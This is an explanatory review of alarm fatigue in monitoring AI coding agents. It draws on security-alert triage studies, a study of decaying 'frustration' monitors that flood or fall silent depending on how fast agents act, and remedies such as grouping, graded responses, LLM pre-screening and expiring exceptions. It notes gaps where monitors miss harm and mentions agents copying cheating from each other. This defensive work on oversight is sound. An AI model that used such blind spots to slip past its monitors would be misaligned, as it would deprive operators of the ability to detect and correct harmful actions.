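Like operators of AI agents, security analysts have to decide from logs whether unusual activity is harmful. Experiments on how alarms affect these analysts have long been rare. *Cry Wolf* (2020) noted how few had been published, and offered a platform and a set of real alerts to make them easier to run. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a trial with 25 students and 15 practitioners, but leaves it to future work because of limited resources and the need for ethics approval.

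Such experiments could use measures from the 2026 survey of security alert screening. Its definition of alert fatigue includes false positives, the share of alerts that nobody investigates, and the fall in an analyst's accuracy over a shift. An operator of AI agents could track uninvestigated alerts by recording which alarms somebody opened, and could check for falling accuracy by mixing a few known cases into the queue.

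Measurements of people who supervise AI agents seem to be even rarer. One finding suggests that the job is hard even without an alarm flood. When three trained annotators marked where they would have interrupted a coding agent, their agreement on location was 0.047, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Alarms that depend on how fast agents work

That finding comes from earlier work by Manvendra Modgil. A later study, *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026), shows how a seemingly harmless design choice can produce an alarm flood. It examines monitors that give past events less weight as clock time passes. The main monitor keeps a "frustration" score, which rises with certain events in an agent's log and otherwise falls towards a resting level, halving its distance from that level every 150 seconds. The monitor raises an alarm at every action where the score is at least 0.7.

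Modgil replayed 20 recorded coding runs of 25 to 59 actions each and changed only the time between actions. The last column of the table shows a second trigger, which raises an alarm only when the score crosses 0.7 from below and can't raise another until the score has fallen below 0.5.

| Seconds between actions | Runs that reached 0.7 | Median alarms per run | Median alarms, crossings only |
|---|---|---|---|
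| 0 | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 5 | 19 | 16 | 1 |
| 15 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| 30 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents took the same actions in every row. With one second between actions, the monitor stayed in alarm from the first crossing to the end of the run, and with long gaps it raised no alarms.

The cause is easier to see in a simpler monitor that Modgil tested, which adds 0.15 to a running total for each error and raises an alarm when the total passes 0.7. The total halves every 150 seconds. With actions one second apart, it loses less than 0.5% between actions, so five errors in a row cause an alarm. With actions a minute apart, it loses 24% between actions, so even if every action failed, the total would level off at 0.62 and never cause an alarm.

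A CUSUM that counted actions instead of seconds raised the same alarms at every speed. It added 1 for each error, subtracted 0.1 for each action and raised an alarm whenever the total was at least 1. But it raised about 26 alarms in a typical run, because its total stayed above the threshold and nothing reset it.

A chart that counts actions also raises more false alarms per hour when the agent works faster. In five live runs that Modgil timed, the median gap between actions was 1.53 seconds. A CUSUM with an ARL0 of 465 actions would raise a false alarm about every 12 minutes for each agent working at that pace.

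The timed runs used a small, fast model on small projects. The first version of Modgil's paper said that real coding agents generally work fast enough to keep such a monitor in constant alarm. The corrected version limits this claim to the setup it measured and cites a companion study in which a commercial system with stronger models worked more slowly. In that system's shorter sessions, the score had too little evidence to build up. On one team, the same monitor could therefore sound constant alarms for an agent that calls tools every second and gather too little evidence to raise an alarm for one that waits for a person's approval.

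Raising alarms only at crossings stopped the repeated alarms, with at most three per run in any test, but it didn't identify the moments when people would have stepped in. Modgil compared four similar triggers with the annotators' choices on one run. Only two alarms matched a point that at least two annotators had chosen, and both came from a trigger that was in alarm most of the time. Because the annotators barely agreed, this test is weak evidence about whether the crossings were useful moments to intervene.

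### What each remedy gives up

The simplest remedy is to raise one alarm per event. This would have helped in the study of team reward, where the detector kept raising alarms after it had found the change. But an operator who misses the single alarm gets no reminder, and a second problem that begins while the score is still high raises no alarm. A display that keeps showing which agents are above the threshold, without sounding again, would remind the operator but would not signal the second problem.

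Grouping turns many related alarms into one case. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tests a version that security teams already use. It gives an alert a higher score if the rule that triggered it is marked as severe, if many alerts or many different kinds of alert occur on the same machine around the same time, if that kind of alert is rare, or if it doesn't recur on a regular schedule. Analysts then start with the highest scores and work down.

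The combined score had an average AUROC of 0.92 across eight sets of alerts, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. One security centre that adopted the approach reported that the share of alerts that were real rose from 7% to 33%. Uetz and colleagues tested the ranking on recorded alerts, without analysts, and assumed that every alert takes the same time to review. As with the agent monitors, a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that most alerts at the top of the list are real.

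For a team of agents, it makes sense to group alarms from agents that read each other's messages or use the same tool. If agents copied cheating from each other, this would turn dozens of alarms into one case. The drawbacks are that a failure involving one agent and one kind of alarm ranks low, and two unrelated problems may end up in the same group.

A persistence rule triggers an alarm only if the signal lasts. If a Shewhart chart requires two readings in a row outside its three-sigma limits before an alarm, its ARL0 rises from 370 readings to roughly 138,000. But the average wait to detect a one-sigma shift also rises, from 44 readings to nearly 2,000. A CUSUM with that higher ARL0 would detect the same shift in about 22 readings on average. Persistence rules are useless against harm that a single action can do.

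Graded responses reserve people's attention for the strongest signals. An operator could save more detailed logs when an agent's CUSUM passes 5, require approval for risky actions at 8.9 and call someone at 11.7. For a one-sigma shift, the extra logging would begin after about 10 readings and the call would come after about 24, so the person called would have a detailed record of what happened in between. The lower-level responses must be harmless when the alarm is false, because false alarms would trigger the first one about 793 times a day. Pausing the agent each time would needlessly interrupt every agent about three times a day.

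The top grade also has to stay rare. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends that about 80% of alarms be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. Staff in the Swedish emergency departments answered severe alarms quickly even when the total was high, which is some evidence that grading works.

An automatic check can screen each alarm before a person sees it. In the example with 10,000 tasks, suppose a language model dismisses 90% of the false alarms and passes on 90% of the real ones. A person then reviews 18 cases a day instead of 109, and nearly half are real. If the two stages' errors are independent, together they catch 81% of harmful tasks, compared with 90% for the first stage alone. If the second stage tends to dismiss certain kinds of harm, the person may never see them.

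Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) explain in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* why good overall agreement with experts doesn't rule this out. In their hypothetical example, a model and clinicians agree on 90 of 100 medical notes. If only five notes are unsafe, the model can miss all five and still agree with clinicians on 90. They also cite an evaluation in which models passed 89% to 100% of the answers physicians had rated unsafe.

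They recommend that people also review a random sample of the cases the model didn't flag, because a model can't refer a failure it doesn't recognise. The sample gives an estimate of what the system misses, but it takes a lot of work when failures are rare. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 300 random cases can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of such cases are harmful. In the example with 10,000 tasks, there could still be almost 100 missed cases a day.

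The most tempting way to reduce alarms is to add exceptions for whatever keeps triggering them. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U studied nine years of changes to a public collection of security rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force three years later. Exceptions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one covering a type of attack. An attacker without special privileges could exploit 64.1% of the exceptions based on a file's name or location by choosing a suitable filename.

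Control rooms have a safer version called shelving. An operator silences an alarm for a limited time, and it then returns automatically. An exception for a team of agents could also expire automatically, for example whenever the agents get a new model or new tools.

### Products and official standards

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026, combines several of these remedies. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a fast statistical pass over all of an organisation's agent traffic, followed by a language model that examines the unusual sessions in depth. Each finding has a severity level, an explanation and recommended actions, and appears in the same queue as the organisation's other security findings. The system covers risks including cascading failures, in which faults spread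 or agents' actions amplify each other.

In one example, an agent retrieves an entire product catalogue by repeatedly asking for the next 100 items. The pattern is unusual, though it may cause no errors and break no explicit rule. Whether the session deserves a person's attention depends on why the user wanted the catalogue, which a statistical pass can't determine. Google is also working on a way for customers to write their own detectors and test them on past traffic, which would let them count the alarms before anyone has to respond to them. Pogorelec gives no figures for how many findings the system produces or how many are false.

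The Australian Government's technical standard for agentic AI requires agencies to monitor each agent continuously and the system as a whole. It suggests tracking the sequence of agents' actions, their interactions and any conflicts between them. It also recommends a "control tower", a central place where staff can see which agents are running and what risks they pose.

The standard sets no limit on how many alarms one person should receive. HSE, the British safety regulator, states in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response, but the standard has no equivalent principle. An agency could put one person in a control tower in charge of 256 agents, chart each agent with h = 5 and still satisfy the monitoring requirement, even though that person would receive a false alarm every two minutes.
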